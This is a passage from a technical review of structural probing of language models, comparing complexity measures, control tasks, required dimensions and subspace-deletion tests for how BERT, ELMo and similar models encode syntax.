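In Basque and Finnish, fastText wins when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm and BERT wins when it is measured by rank, even though the task, the vectors and the linear form of the probe are the same. In Marathi, the winner changes from BERT to fastText when complexity is measured by memorisation. Only English and Turkish have the same winner under every measure. Many of the gaps are 0.01 or 0.02, which could easily be noise, but the Finnish reversal is larger.

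In English, RoBERTa has a lower hypervolume than BERT under the nuclear norm (0.87 versus 0.91) but a slightly higher one under rank (0.81 versus 0.80). This could happen if RoBERTa's useful directions varied less than BERT's, since the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors and rank does not.

Plotting accuracy against the nuclear norm has a deeper problem. Shrinking every entry of a tagging probe's matrix by the same factor lowers its norm but leaves the highest-scoring tag unchanged. Any probe can therefore be scaled to a norm as close to zero as we like without losing accuracy, so the frontier of all possible linear probes is a flat line at the best accuracy. The published curves rise because the training loss rewards confident predictions, which need larger weights. Under a heavy penalty, training trades accuracy on some words for confidence on others. The curves therefore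 show what penalised training produces, and a different loss could give a different curve for the same vectors.

The same applies to distance probes. Halving B halves its nuclear norm but leaves the minimum spanning tree and the order of the distances unchanged, so UUAS and distance correlation don't change. Shrinking B this way does not lower its rank.

### Full parsing and shuffled labels

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the labelling tasks were too easy to reveal what contextual vectors add, and moved on to full dependency parsing. Their parser is a simplified version of the standard biaffine parser. It passes each word's vector through two neural networks, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix then combines the outputs into a score for every possible head-dependent pair, and the parser converts these scores into probabilities for each word's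 head. They measure accuracy as the share of words assigned the correct head, which, unlike UUAS, takes edge direction into account.

To measure complexity, they trained each design of parser again on the same sentences with the heads shuffled within each sentence, so that the links usually no longer formed a tree. The accuracy on these training sentences is the parser's complexity. Since the shuffled heads follow no rule, only a parser with room to memorise them can score well. (Control tasks, another check with random labels, give every occurrence of a word the same label and test on new text.)

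| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

BERT is now well ahead in English, Basque and Finnish, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors encode much more syntax. Marathi is an exception. Its treebank has fewer than 500 sentences, so probes can memorise it easily and the hypervolumes may be unreliable.

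These results are hard to compare with the earlier nuclear-norm results because the task, the probe and the complexity measure all changed together. The appendix helps to separate their effects. If we keep shuffled labels as the measure and neural networks as the probes, BERT's lead over fastText in English grows from 0.04 in part-of-speech labelling to 0.11 in arc labelling and 0.17 in parsing. This supports the view that harder tasks separate the two better. But when Pimentel and colleagues plotted parsing accuracy against the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors were again the best for very simple probes. So one-hot vectors seem to have dropped from the top of the rankings because of the new measure rather than the harder task.

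The shuffled-label measure is also biased, because it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. fastText gives every occurrence of "the" the same vector, which makes it harder to memorise a different random head for each one. BERT's vectors differ each time, so the same parser can count as more complex when it uses BERT. This counts against BERT in the hypervolume and makes its lead more impressive. Random and one-hot vectors both only identify the word, but random vectors do better in every language, possibly because the adjustable one-hot vectors make memorisation easier.

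None of these curves is a rank or norm frontier for the distance probe. The biaffine parser has a separate network for each role, can include hidden layers, and doesn't have to place words at consistent distances. If its accuracy stopped rising at some level of memorisation, we would learn nothing about the 64 to 128 dimensions at which distance probes level off. The rank results for labelling don't help either, because a tagging matrix has one row per tag, so its rank can't exceed about 17.

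### What the measures describe

A complexity measure can describe a single trained probe, which is one particular matrix, or the family of all probes that a given design could learn, such as all distance probes with 64 rows. Pimentel and colleagues also separate capacity, meaning what the design can represent, from bias, meaning which of those possibilities training tends to produce.

A limit on rank restricts the capacity of a family of probes, since a probe with 64 rows can't represent a map of rank 65. The nuclear norm is a property of a trained matrix, and penalising it favours matrices with a small norm without ruling any out. Accuracy on shuffled labels estimates the capacity of a family under particular training settings. It gives every probe in the family the same complexity, so a square distance probe that uses ten directions counts as no simpler than one that uses 700.

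The distinction between capacity and bias is not always sharp. For a linear tagger, the training loss and the nuclear norm are both convex, so the solution for a given penalty also has the lowest training loss among all matrices whose norm is no larger. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a hard limit on the norm. The factored distance probes described earlier lack this guarantee because their loss is not convex in B.

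### Description length and priors

Description length measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that one person has to send the correct labels to another who has only the word vectors. A good probe shortens the message, but the sender has to transmit the probe too, at least indirectly. Their variational code counts the bits for both the labels and the probe. Their online code sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one, so the message is shorter when the probe learns quickly from the vectors.

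Code length can distinguish real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. With ELMo's context-free layer, Voita and Titov's probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7 per cent accuracy and random tags, fixed for each word, with 96.3 per cent. But the variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. More recently, *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 language-model training runs, reported code length alongside the F1 score for tasks that include syntactic dependencies.

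The length of the code for a probe depends on a prior, a distribution fixed in advance that says which probes are likely. Likely probes get short codes. Pimentel and colleagues point out that one can choose the prior to favour almost any probe. They also try to connect their frontier to description length by using a prior proportional to

exp(−(λ/2) ‖W‖∗²)

where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm of the probe's matrix W. They state that this is a matrix normal distribution, which in this case means that all entries of W are independent normal variables with the same variance. This is a mistake, and it rests on the confusion of norms mentioned earlier. The exponent of the matrix normal contains the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared singular values), while the prior above contains the square of their sum:

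(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + 2σ₁σ₂ + …

The two agree only if every cross term is zero, which requires a rank of at most 1. The difference matters especially for low-rank probes. A matrix with one singular value of √8 and a matrix with eight singular values of 1 are equally likely under the matrix normal, because the squared singular values add up to 8 in both cases. Under the nuclear-norm prior, the exponents are proportional to 8 and 64, so the rank-1 matrix is far more likely. The matrix normal corresponds to ordinary weight decay on W.

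The mistake doesn't affect the frontiers, because Pimentel and colleagues penalized the unsquared nuclear norm when training their probes. That penalty corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖∗), which is a valid distribution but not a Gaussian one.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score each type of vector by its Bayesian evidence, which avoids having to choose a point on the frontier. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the probes that a prior allows. A prior spread over very many probes gets a low average, so needless complexity automatically lowers the score. They criticise the Pareto hypervolume for depending on a complexity measure and say that their method does not. It still depends on which probes and priors they include, though choosing the best one for each type of vector reduces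 this dependence. They too found that fastText beats BERT on every word-level task in Turkish, and suggest that fastText's use of word pieces suits a language that builds words from chains of suffixes. Their finding and the Turkish column above together make the result fairly robust.

The two groups disagree about whether simple probes overfit. Pimentel and colleagues argue that their linear probes have so few inputs and so much training data that any penalty should reduce accuracy on new text. Immer and colleagues found that weakly penalised linear probes did overfit in German part-of-speech labelling with BERT. They kept the words in the test data out of the training data, which makes overfitting easier to detect. A distance probe with a million entries in B can overfit more easily than either group's linear taggers, so the right-hand end of its frontier needs checking on new sentences.

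### The same probe with another loss

Changing only the loss can shift a distance probe's accuracy by more than the gap between ELMo and BERT-large. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the distance function with its matrix B but trained it with the structured perceptron loss from the parsing literature. This loss is the sum of the predicted lengths of the true tree's edges minus the total length of the predicted minimum spanning tree.

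In the four-word example, using squared distances, the true tree has a total length of 3.25 and the spanning tree 2.25, so the loss is 1. All of it comes from the missed edge, because the other two edges are in both trees and cancel. The probe's error of 1.25 on "often" and "cats" adds nothing to this loss, though it would add to the usual one.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the two losses in nine languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT. The perceptron version had the higher UUAS in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When they turned each set of predictions into a tree and measured distances along it, the average gap in correlation shrank to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers already know well, and argue that anyone who proposes a new score should justify it.

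Their search also tuned the rank, learning rate and dropout separately for each version and language. The two English probes may therefore have had different ranks, which could explain some of the 11.1-point gain, but is unlikely to explain much of it if accuracy is flat beyond rank 64 or 128.

If the perceptron's gain in UUAS holds at a fixed rank, a sweep with the usual loss falls well short of the UUAS frontier. The two sweeps may also flatten at different ranks, because the perceptron only has to separate edges from non-edges, and a correct spanning tree needs fewer dimensions than correct distances. With distance correlation as a third objective, neither version of the probe dominates the other.

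### A frontier for distance probes

A useful frontier for distance probes would plot accuracy against rank, from 1 to the full width of the vectors, and show the best probe that any of several training losses finds at each rank. UUAS and distance correlation would need separate plots. To keep chance from inflating the scores, one would choose the best probe at each rank on one set of sentences and score it on another, averaging over several random starts. The full sweep should appear next to the frontier so that any decline from overfitting stays visible.

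The nuclear norm could serve as a second complexity axis if the vectors had a common scale. The vertical axis would then have to be the error in the predicted distances because, unlike UUAS and distance correlation, that error changes when B shrinks. The norm wouldn't work with the perceptron loss, because setting B = 0 makes that loss zero without recovering any tree. Both plots should include one-hot vectors, along with a count of their parameters.

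The closest published example appears to be *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021). It compares two ways of reading syntax from BERT-base and plots the accuracy of each against the number of bits needed to describe it. The first adds a small neural network on top of BERT, with its rank limited to values from 1 to 768. The second switches off some of BERT's own weights instead of adding a network, with one bit for each weight or group of weights. Both end in a trained biaffine parser, which the bit counts seem to leave out.

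The method that switches off weights was more accurate than the added network at every complexity, and at full size it reached a labeled attachment score of 86.9, against 76.7. It parsed well with only 72 bits, one for each of BERT's large weight matrices, while the added network's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. If each parameter counts as one bit, 20,000 bits corresponds to a rank of about 13. That is well below 64, but a network followed by a trained parser can do more with each dimension than a distance probe can.

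Recent studies of distance probes tend to report accuracy at a single rank. Chen and Chin, for example, give peak distance correlations between 0.65 and 0.76 for 13 models, all using probes with 64 rows. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the sentences instead of the probe. They found that accuracy on the link between subject and verb depends strongly on both how deeply the clause is nested and how far apart the words are. A frontier averaged over all sentences could therefore hide a difference in the rank that easy and hard sentences need.

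## Required rank for syntax, for random targets and for untrained models

A plateau at rank 64 is evidence of a compact code for syntax only if the probe needs more dimensions for comparable targets with no linguistic content, or for vectors from models that have learned no language. If these controls level off at the same rank, the plateau could come from the probe, the score or the general shape of trees. Most published comparisons use probes that label words or pick their heads, rather than distance probes. In these comparisons, parts of speech need far fewer dimensions than random labels, but picking each word's head, the task closest to recovering a tree, needs about as many as its random counterpart.

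### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. New sentences consist mostly of known words, so a probe can do well on this control task by memorising each word's tag, but grammar does not help. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

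They trained taggers on ELMo's first contextual layer and limited their rank to 2, 4, 10 or 45. Without a limit, the linear tagger scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones. At rank 10 it scored 97.0 and 64.0, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, rose from 26.0 to 33.0.

The vectors, sentences and number of labels were the same for both tasks, so the difference must come from how the labels relate to the vectors. Real tags mostly group words whose vectors are already similar. Random tags may separate "Monday" from "Tuesday", which requires directions that a probe for real tags doesn't need. Any target, grammatical or not, would therefore look compact next to this control if it followed the main groupings of the vectors. The contrast at rank 10 is modest, since the tagger kept nine tenths of its accuracy on random tags.

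For dependency edges, the probe must pick each word's head from the words of the sentence. In the control, each vocabulary word is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for this task, a bilinear one, scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix. It achieved 89.0 on real heads and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6.

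They tried ranks of 5, 10, 50 and 100 here, with weaker results. As the best way to make each probe more selective, they chose weight decay over a rank limit for the bilinear probe and for a network with one hidden layer. They chose a size limit, of 50 units, only for a network with two hidden layers. This limit lowered real accuracy from 93.9 to 92.8 and control accuracy from 92.0 to 89.8. The drop in control accuracy was thus about twice the drop in real accuracy, whereas in tagging it was 36 times as large.

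### The smallest sufficient dimension

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, searched for the dimension each task requires. Their probe projects each word vector linearly to d numbers and passes them to a small neural network with one hidden layer. They trained the projection and the network together for every d from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on up to the full width. For each task they report the smallest d whose accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the best, a generous tolerance for a saturation point. The network can use information in the d numbers that a linear probe would miss.

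The tasks were tagging, head prediction and relation labelling, in which the probe predicts the grammatical relation between two linked words. The controls for tagging and head prediction come from Hewitt and Liang. The control for relation labelling assigns each pair of vocabulary words one of 45 labels at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the required dimension in brackets.

| Vectors | Tags | Random tags | Relations | Random relations | Heads | Random heads |
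|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 93 (5) | 88 (256) | 93 (3) | 40 (512) | 84 (13) | 82 (17) |
| ELMo layer 2 | 93 (6) | 82 (256) | 92 (4) | 33 (256) | 79 (21) | 78 (23) |
| BERT-base layer 0 | 81 (4) | 77 (26) | 83 (6) | 47 (256) | 60 (13) | 80 (7) |
| BERT-base layer 1 | 84 (5) | 80 (128) | 88 (6) | 43 (256) | 71 (17) | 80 (9) |
| BERT-base layer 4 | 88 (6) | 80 (128) | 90 (5) | 38 (256) | 77 (13) | 79 (10) |
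| BERT-base layer 8 | 88 (7) | 75 (256) | 90 (5) | 25 (64) | 81 (13) | 71 (12) |
| BERT-base layer 12 | 85 (10) | 68 (256) | 88 (6) | 20 (24) | 76 (20) | 65 (11) |

In layer 8 of BERT, real tags need 7 dimensions and random tags 256, while real relations need 5 and random ones 64. Hernandez and Andreas conclude that linguistic features in particular occupy low-dimensional subspaces. Head prediction doesn't fit this conclusion, because real heads need 13 dimensions in that layer and random heads 12. Random heads need fewer dimensions than real heads in all five BERT layers, and only two to four more in ELMo.

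The comparison is less fair for relations than for tags, because the probe never learns the random relations well. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a similar control and points out that it is inherently harder than labelling single words, since there are more pairs of words than words. Many pairs in the test sentences never occur in training, so no probe could have learned their labels. From layer 0 to layer 12 of BERT, the required dimension for random relations falls from 256 to 24 while accuracy falls from 47 to 20 per cent. Extra dimensions improve accuracy less at layer 12, and a tolerance of 5 points is a large share of that improvement, so the smaller required dimension doesn't mean that the later layer stores random relations more compactly.

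We can't dismiss the result for heads in the same way, since the probe learns the real and random versions about equally well.

### Why random heads need so few dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the head control is too easy. It has only three behaviours, so the network might memorise the right one for each word using a non-linear boundary. They cite the lower accuracy of linear probes on this control as support.

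Their linear results don't support the non-linear part of this explanation very well. (For heads, the "linear" probe is presumably bilinear, since adding up a separate score for each word would give every word in the sentence the same head.) If non-linear memorisation made random heads easy to predict, the linear probe should fall further short of the network on random heads than on real ones. Across the five BERT layers, it falls 1 to 5 points short on random heads and 3 to 10 points short on real ones. With 12 dimensions on layer 8, it scores 67 per cent on random heads, compared with 71 for the network, and with all 768 dimensions it scores 70. It does fall far short on random tags, scoring 60 on layer 8 against the network's 75.

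The small number of behaviours is a better explanation, and it doesn't require a neural network. Thomas Cover proved that a linear boundary in D dimensions can typically split up to about 2D points into two arbitrary groups. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so the limit would be about 1,500 words if each word had a single vector. The 1,500 most frequent words make up well over half of ordinary text. Splitting them into two groups takes only one direction, because the probe can choose any direction in the 768-dimensional space. Three groups need two directions. A rank limit therefore does little to prevent memorisation when there are few labels.

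The probe must also recognise the first word, the last word and the word itself. The orthogonal probe showed that BERT's vectors encode word position in very few directions, so the probe can get part of the answer from them, even though the task is meant to be non-linguistic.

The number of dimensions a control needs thus depends on how many behaviours the researcher puts into it. With 45 rules for choosing a head, such as "attach to the word two places to the left", random heads might well need more than 13 dimensions. The tie between real and random heads is therefore weak evidence against a compact code for heads, but it also means there is no control against which 13 dimensions looks small.

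### Untrained BERT

In an appendix to *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry*, Hernandez and Andreas repeat the search on a BERT with random weights. These are the results for layer 8:

| Model | Tags | Random tags | Relations | Random relations | Heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 88 (7) | 75 (256) | 90 (5) | 25 (64) | 81 (13) | 71 (12) |
| Untrained | 68 (9) | 14 (1) | 13 (6) | 11 (1) | 43 (12) | 34 (1) |

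Training nearly doubles the accuracy of head prediction but only raises the required dimension from 12 to 13, so the dimensions alone are not enough to tell which model has learned English. The difference is clearer for tags in the early layers. In layer 1, for example, predicting tags requires 14 dimensions in the untrained model and 5 in the trained one.

Random heads appear to need only one dimension, which shows how a saturation point can mislead. Assigning every word the same behaviour would be right about a third of the time, so a probe with 34 per cent accuracy has learned almost nothing. Its curve is flat because extra dimensions don't help, so the smallest number of dimensions tested automatically counts as sufficient.

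Two other studies measured syntax in untrained transformers but did not vary the rank on them. Cao and colleagues reset BERT-base in two ways before training a parser on top of it. Their added neural network reached a labeled attachment score of 76.7 on the trained model, 54.1 when they reset everything except the word embeddings, and 42.8 when they reset those too. Keeping the trained embeddings therefore adds about 11 points, so "untrained" can mean two quite different baselines. Cao and colleagues varied the network's rank only on the trained model.

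Hernández López and colleagues also compared their AST-Probe on trained and randomly initialised versions of CodeBERT, a model of computer code, using 128 dimensions throughout. For Python, F1 was 0.75 for the trained model and 0.37 for the random one. They varied the number of dimensions only for trained models, where performance peaked between 64 and 128. An untrained model might peak in the same range, in which case the peak would be little evidence of what the model learned in training.

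### Thirteen dimensions for heads and 64 for distances

Predicting heads and predicting distances are different tasks, so the same BERT vectors could require 13 dimensions for the first and 64 for the second. The 13 should therefore not be read as a better estimate of the size of BERT's syntactic subspace.

Two dimensions are enough for perfect head prediction in a sentence of any length if a model represents each word by two numbers, its own position and the position of its head, with 0 for the root. "Dogs often chase cats" becomes (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 0) and (4, 3). A small network can then find every head by matching the dependent's second number to another word's first number.

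No distance probe can recover this tree from the same numbers. "Dogs", "often" and "cats" lie on a line, with "often" in the middle, and they stay on a line in that order under any linear map that keeps them apart. The correct spanning tree would require "chase" to be closer than "often" to both "dogs" and "cats", which is impossible because a point between two others has the smallest possible total distance to them. Mapping all three to the same point doesn't help either, because the spanning tree would then link them to one another. The distance probe has to compare each feature with itself, unlike the head predictor, which can compare one feature of the head with a different feature of the dependent.

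The distance probe's training target is also harder to fit because it includes all pairs of words, and an exact fit to a sentence of n words requires n − 1 dimensions.

The choice of probe can change the required dimension even when the target stays the same. On ELMo's first layer, Hernandez and Andreas's network needs 256 dimensions for random tags. Hewitt and Liang's linear tagger needs at most 45 to reach its full accuracy on the same control, because a linear tagger with 45 labels can't have a rank above 45. That accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the network, which can use more dimensions than the linear tagger.

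The tolerances differ too. Hewitt and Manning reported that gains ended at rank 64 or 128, whereas Hernandez and Andreas accepted a loss of 5 points. In the invented rank sweep earlier, a 5-point tolerance gives a saturation point of 32.

### Control accuracy depends on the vectors too

Control tasks are supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself, on the assumption that the language model can't have encoded a random labelling. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control tasks on GPT-2 with trained weights and with random ones. If the probe learned the control tasks entirely by itself, its accuracy on them would be the same with both sets of weights.

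| Probe | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for every probe. It fell most for prompting, in which researchers train a sequence of vectors placed before the sentence to make GPT-2 itself output the label. The probes also rank differently under the two kinds of control. Prompting had the lowest accuracy on the untrained model, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most common tag, yet it had the lowest selectivity on the trained model.

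The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang's results support it. Their linear tagger's control accuracy was 71.2 on ELMo's first layer, 65.2 on its second and 75.7 on an untrained recurrent layer. The untrained layer takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input and evidently leaves the words easy to recognise. They attribute the differences to how easily a probe can read word identity from each layer. Random weights can therefore raise or lower control accuracy, depending on how much word information they preserve.

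Required dimensions have the same problem. Random tags need 26 dimensions in layer 0 of BERT and 256 in layer 8, although the labels and the type of probe are the same, while real tags need only 4 and 7. The gap grows almost entirely because word identity becomes harder to read, and changes in how BERT represents grammar contribute very little.

This means that subtracting a control's score doesn't give a pure measure of the model, but controls are still useful in rank sweeps. A sweep tests whether syntax takes fewer directions than other targets *in the same vectors*, and for that comparison the control should depend on the vectors. Comparing two models or layers is harder, because a larger gap between syntax and the control may only mean that word identity is harder to recover from one of them.

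The table also casts doubt on one of the results for untrained BERT. Random weights contain no grammar, so a probe has to predict tags mainly by recognising words, and it should then be able to memorise random tags nearly as well. In untrained GPT-2, the neural network scores 47.9 on real tags and 45.7 on random ones. For untrained BERT, Hernandez and Andreas report 68 and 14. Pieces of words such as "-ing" may help with real tags, but they can hardly explain a gap of that size. Perhaps training on the random tags stopped too early. If so, the required dimension of 1 for random tags is not evidence about untrained vectors.

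### Controls for a distance-probe sweep

A rank sweep with a distance probe needs at least three controls, all covering the same ranks as the sweep on the trained model.

Random trees should match real trees in shape and length, because the length of a link strongly affects whether a probe finds it. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that in center-embedded sentences, where one clause sits inside another, the raw vectors did as well as trained probes at linking subject and verb. Random trees with unusually long links would look hard, and would seem to need many dimensions, for reasons unrelated to syntax. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, the probe needed 399 directions for random trees and 189 for dependency trees, but its correlation on the random trees was so low that the two numbers are hard to compare.

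A simple solution is to give each sentence the tree of another sentence with the same number of words. The trees then have the same shapes, depths and link lengths as real ones but no connection to the words. On new sentences, a probe can use only what it has learned about where links usually fall, such as between neighbours, so the curve shows how much rank that knowledge requires. On the training sentences, the curve also reflects memorisation, so the two curves should be reported separately.

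Unlike Hewitt and Liang's controls, borrowed trees follow no rule that depends on the words. One could add such a rule by giving every vocabulary word a random number and attaching each word to the nearest one with a higher number. In "dogs often chase cats", if the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 1, then "often" is the root, "dogs" and "chase" attach to it, and "cats" attaches to "chase". A word attaches to a neighbour unless its number is higher than both neighbours' numbers, so about two thirds of the links would join neighbours, compared with about half in English, and the rule would need some adjustment to match real link lengths. A distance probe may also do badly on it, because it transforms each word separately, without access to the other words' numbers.

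A non-syntactic target that the probe can learn well would complement the random trees. Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to reproduce the distances between words in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, to keep grammar out of the target. The probe discarded nearly all context, so the same word in ten sentences landed at almost the same point. Sweeping this probe's rank would show how many dimensions such a target needs, though the answer would partly reflect the width of the GloVe vectors.

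A **word-identity baseline** trains distance probes on the real trees but replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word. It follows the "control functions" in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), which remove information from the vectors instead of randomising the labels. In that paper, BERT gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information than such a baseline in only five of eleven languages. For relation labelling, it did better in every language analysed, but by at most 12 per cent. The baseline should be much weaker for trees, since ELMo's context-free vectors scored far below the left-to-right chain. Adding each word's position to its fixed vector would make the baseline stronger, because a probe could then at least link neighbouring words.

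It would be best to include two kinds of untrained model, one that keeps the trained word embeddings and one that resets everything, with several random initialisations of each. A model trained on shuffled sentences is a useful addition because it has learned which words occur together but not their order. Vigneaux and colleagues probed such a model at rank 64 and found that accuracy was generally lower than for ordinary models and hardly depended on how far apart the words were. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", was among the hardest for the probe, though it is one of the easiest in ordinary models. They did not vary the rank, so it is unknown at what rank accuracy would level off for a model trained on shuffled sentences.

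The curves also need a common standard for saturation. In the 2019 results, ELMo's UUAS was 28.1 points above the left-to-right chain, and the untrained recurrent layer's was 10.9 points above. A tolerance of 5 points is 18 per cent of the first gain and 46 per cent of the second, so the untrained model would seem to need fewer dimensions simply because its gain is smaller. A fairer standard would be the rank at which each model reaches, say, 95 per cent of its own gain over the chain. That rank is undefined for a control that never beats the chain, so in that case one can only compare the full curves.

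The trained model's plateau at rank 64 is evidence that syntax is especially compact if the untrained models and the learnable controls keep improving up to several hundred dimensions, and if the trained model's curve also flattens at a lower rank than the random-projection curve described earlier. If the untrained models and controls reach 95 per cent of their gains at the same rank as the trained model, the plateau is not evidence of special compactness.

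## What the selected subspace contains and whether the model uses it

A plateau at rank 64 that held up against all these controls would show only that 64 directions are enough to recover trees. It wouldn't show that the information is confined to those directions, or that the language model uses them to predict words. Experiments on other probes show that deleting the directions a probe reads can leave the information in place, so it is doubtful that the information is confined to these 64 until someone tests it. There is some evidence that BERT uses a representation like the one distance probes read, but it doesn't single out 64 directions. The 64 directions also carry information about particular words, and some rare links in the trees may need more directions even though the curve is flat.

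### A property stored twice

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as the vector (y, y). A rank-1 probe can recover y by reading the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number just as accurately.

The effect on the model depends on which number its later layers use. If they use the first, the deletion ruins performance even though y is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends on y. So we have to check that the deletion removed y before we can interpret a change in performance, or the lack of one.

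The result also depends on which probe training produces. A probe that reads the sum of the two numbers is equally accurate, but deleting its direction, the diagonal (1, 1), leaves (0, 0), because the two numbers always change together and the vectors therefore vary only along that diagonal. In a real model, each copy would be mixed with other information, and neither deletion would have such a clear-cut result.

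Trees stored twice, as in the earlier example, would raise the same problem for deleting the directions that a distance probe reads.

### Deleting directions and probing again

Jiang tested this on small models trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the result of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. The models included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which processes text by updating a running state. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

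Iterative nullspace projection deletes the direction of one linear probe, trains another on the remainder, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. One direction is enough to read parity, but Jiang, who stopped at 100 deletions, removed an average of 66 to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer, depending on the type of model. In one type of recurrent network, new probes were still 86 per cent accurate after 100 deletions. In larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases after 256 deletions.

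These counts overstate how many directions must be deleted. For a property with two values, such as parity, deleting the direction from the average "odd" vector to the average "even" vector is enough to defeat linear probes. The two groups then have the same average, so any linear probe gives them the same average score. Because the usual training loss is convex, the probe can't get a lower loss than it would by ignoring the vectors. Iterative nullspace projection needs more deletions because each probe it trains may point in a different direction, like the probe in the example that used only the first number. The experiment therefore shows that deleting a probe's own directions is an unreliable way to remove information, but it is weaker evidence that the models store parity dozens of times.

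The larger deletions showed that the models needed the directions removed. For parity and permutations, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4 per cent. For brackets, deleting 100 random directions lowered the transformer's accuracy above chance by 59 per cent, so a large deletion should be compared with a random one of the same size.

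None of this involved syntax trees, but the removal test suggested earlier for distance probes should also include a comparison with deleting 64 random directions. In the imaginary model whose syntax fills the whole space, deleting 64 of 1,024 directions would remove only about 6 per cent of each squared distance on average, and the new probe would do almost as well as the old one. If the model instead stored its trees once, in 64 directions, deleting those directions would lower UUAS to about the level of the baselines. The test could therefore distinguish two models whose rank sweeps look the same.

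### Redundancy in BERT

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) looked for redundancy in BERT-base. They split each 768-dimensional vector from the fourth layer in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the syntax tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain 4.8 nats, so most of the information appears to be in both halves.

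The absolute figures are probably too high. The vectors can't contain more information about depth than the entropy of depth itself. An entropy of 2.7 nats would require at least 15 equally likely depths, but most words in newspaper text are only a few edges from the root.

More importantly, the overlap between the two halves is compatible with a compact subspace, because numbers can be redundant when they vary together along a single direction. In Jiang's example, each half of (y, y) contains y, yet the vectors vary along only one direction. BERT's code for depth could also lie along one direction that involves hundreds of the 768 numbers, and a probe could then read it from either half. Hernandez and Andreas found that codes in BERT are spread out like this. Ten or fewer directions were enough to predict parts of speech, but when their search could only keep or drop individual numbers,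 it kept more than half of them.

### Deleting noun and verb directions

Hernandez and Andreas give the clearest demonstration that BERT uses a small subspace. They found three directions that distinguish types of verb and four that distinguish types of noun, such as singular and plural. They deleted each set separately from BERT's last layer, removing less than 1 per cent of the dimensions.

They tested the result on sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", hiding either the subject or the main verb. BERT should give "author" a higher probability than "authors", and "is" a higher probability than "are", even though "senators" is plural. Deleting the noun directions weakened this effect for nouns but changed little for verbs, and deleting the verb directions did the reverse. Neither deletion had much effect on the probability of the right part of speech. The total probability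 of nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun directions, and the total probability of verbs in the verb position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb directions.

Each deletion is a control for the other, so general damage to the vectors can't explain the result. However, BERT computes its prediction directly from the last layer's vector for the hidden word. The directions that separate "author" from "authors" in that vector are almost part of the output, so we learn little from deleting them about how BERT determines which form is correct. These directions also encode categories of single words, so a model could rely on them without representing trees as distances.

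### Changing the tree in BERT's vectors

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, replaced one syntax tree with another instead of deleting syntax. Their test sentences were ambiguous between readings with different trees, as in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the hidden word is "were", the woman saw both of them falling, but if it is "was", she saw the boy, and the dog's fall is a separate statement.

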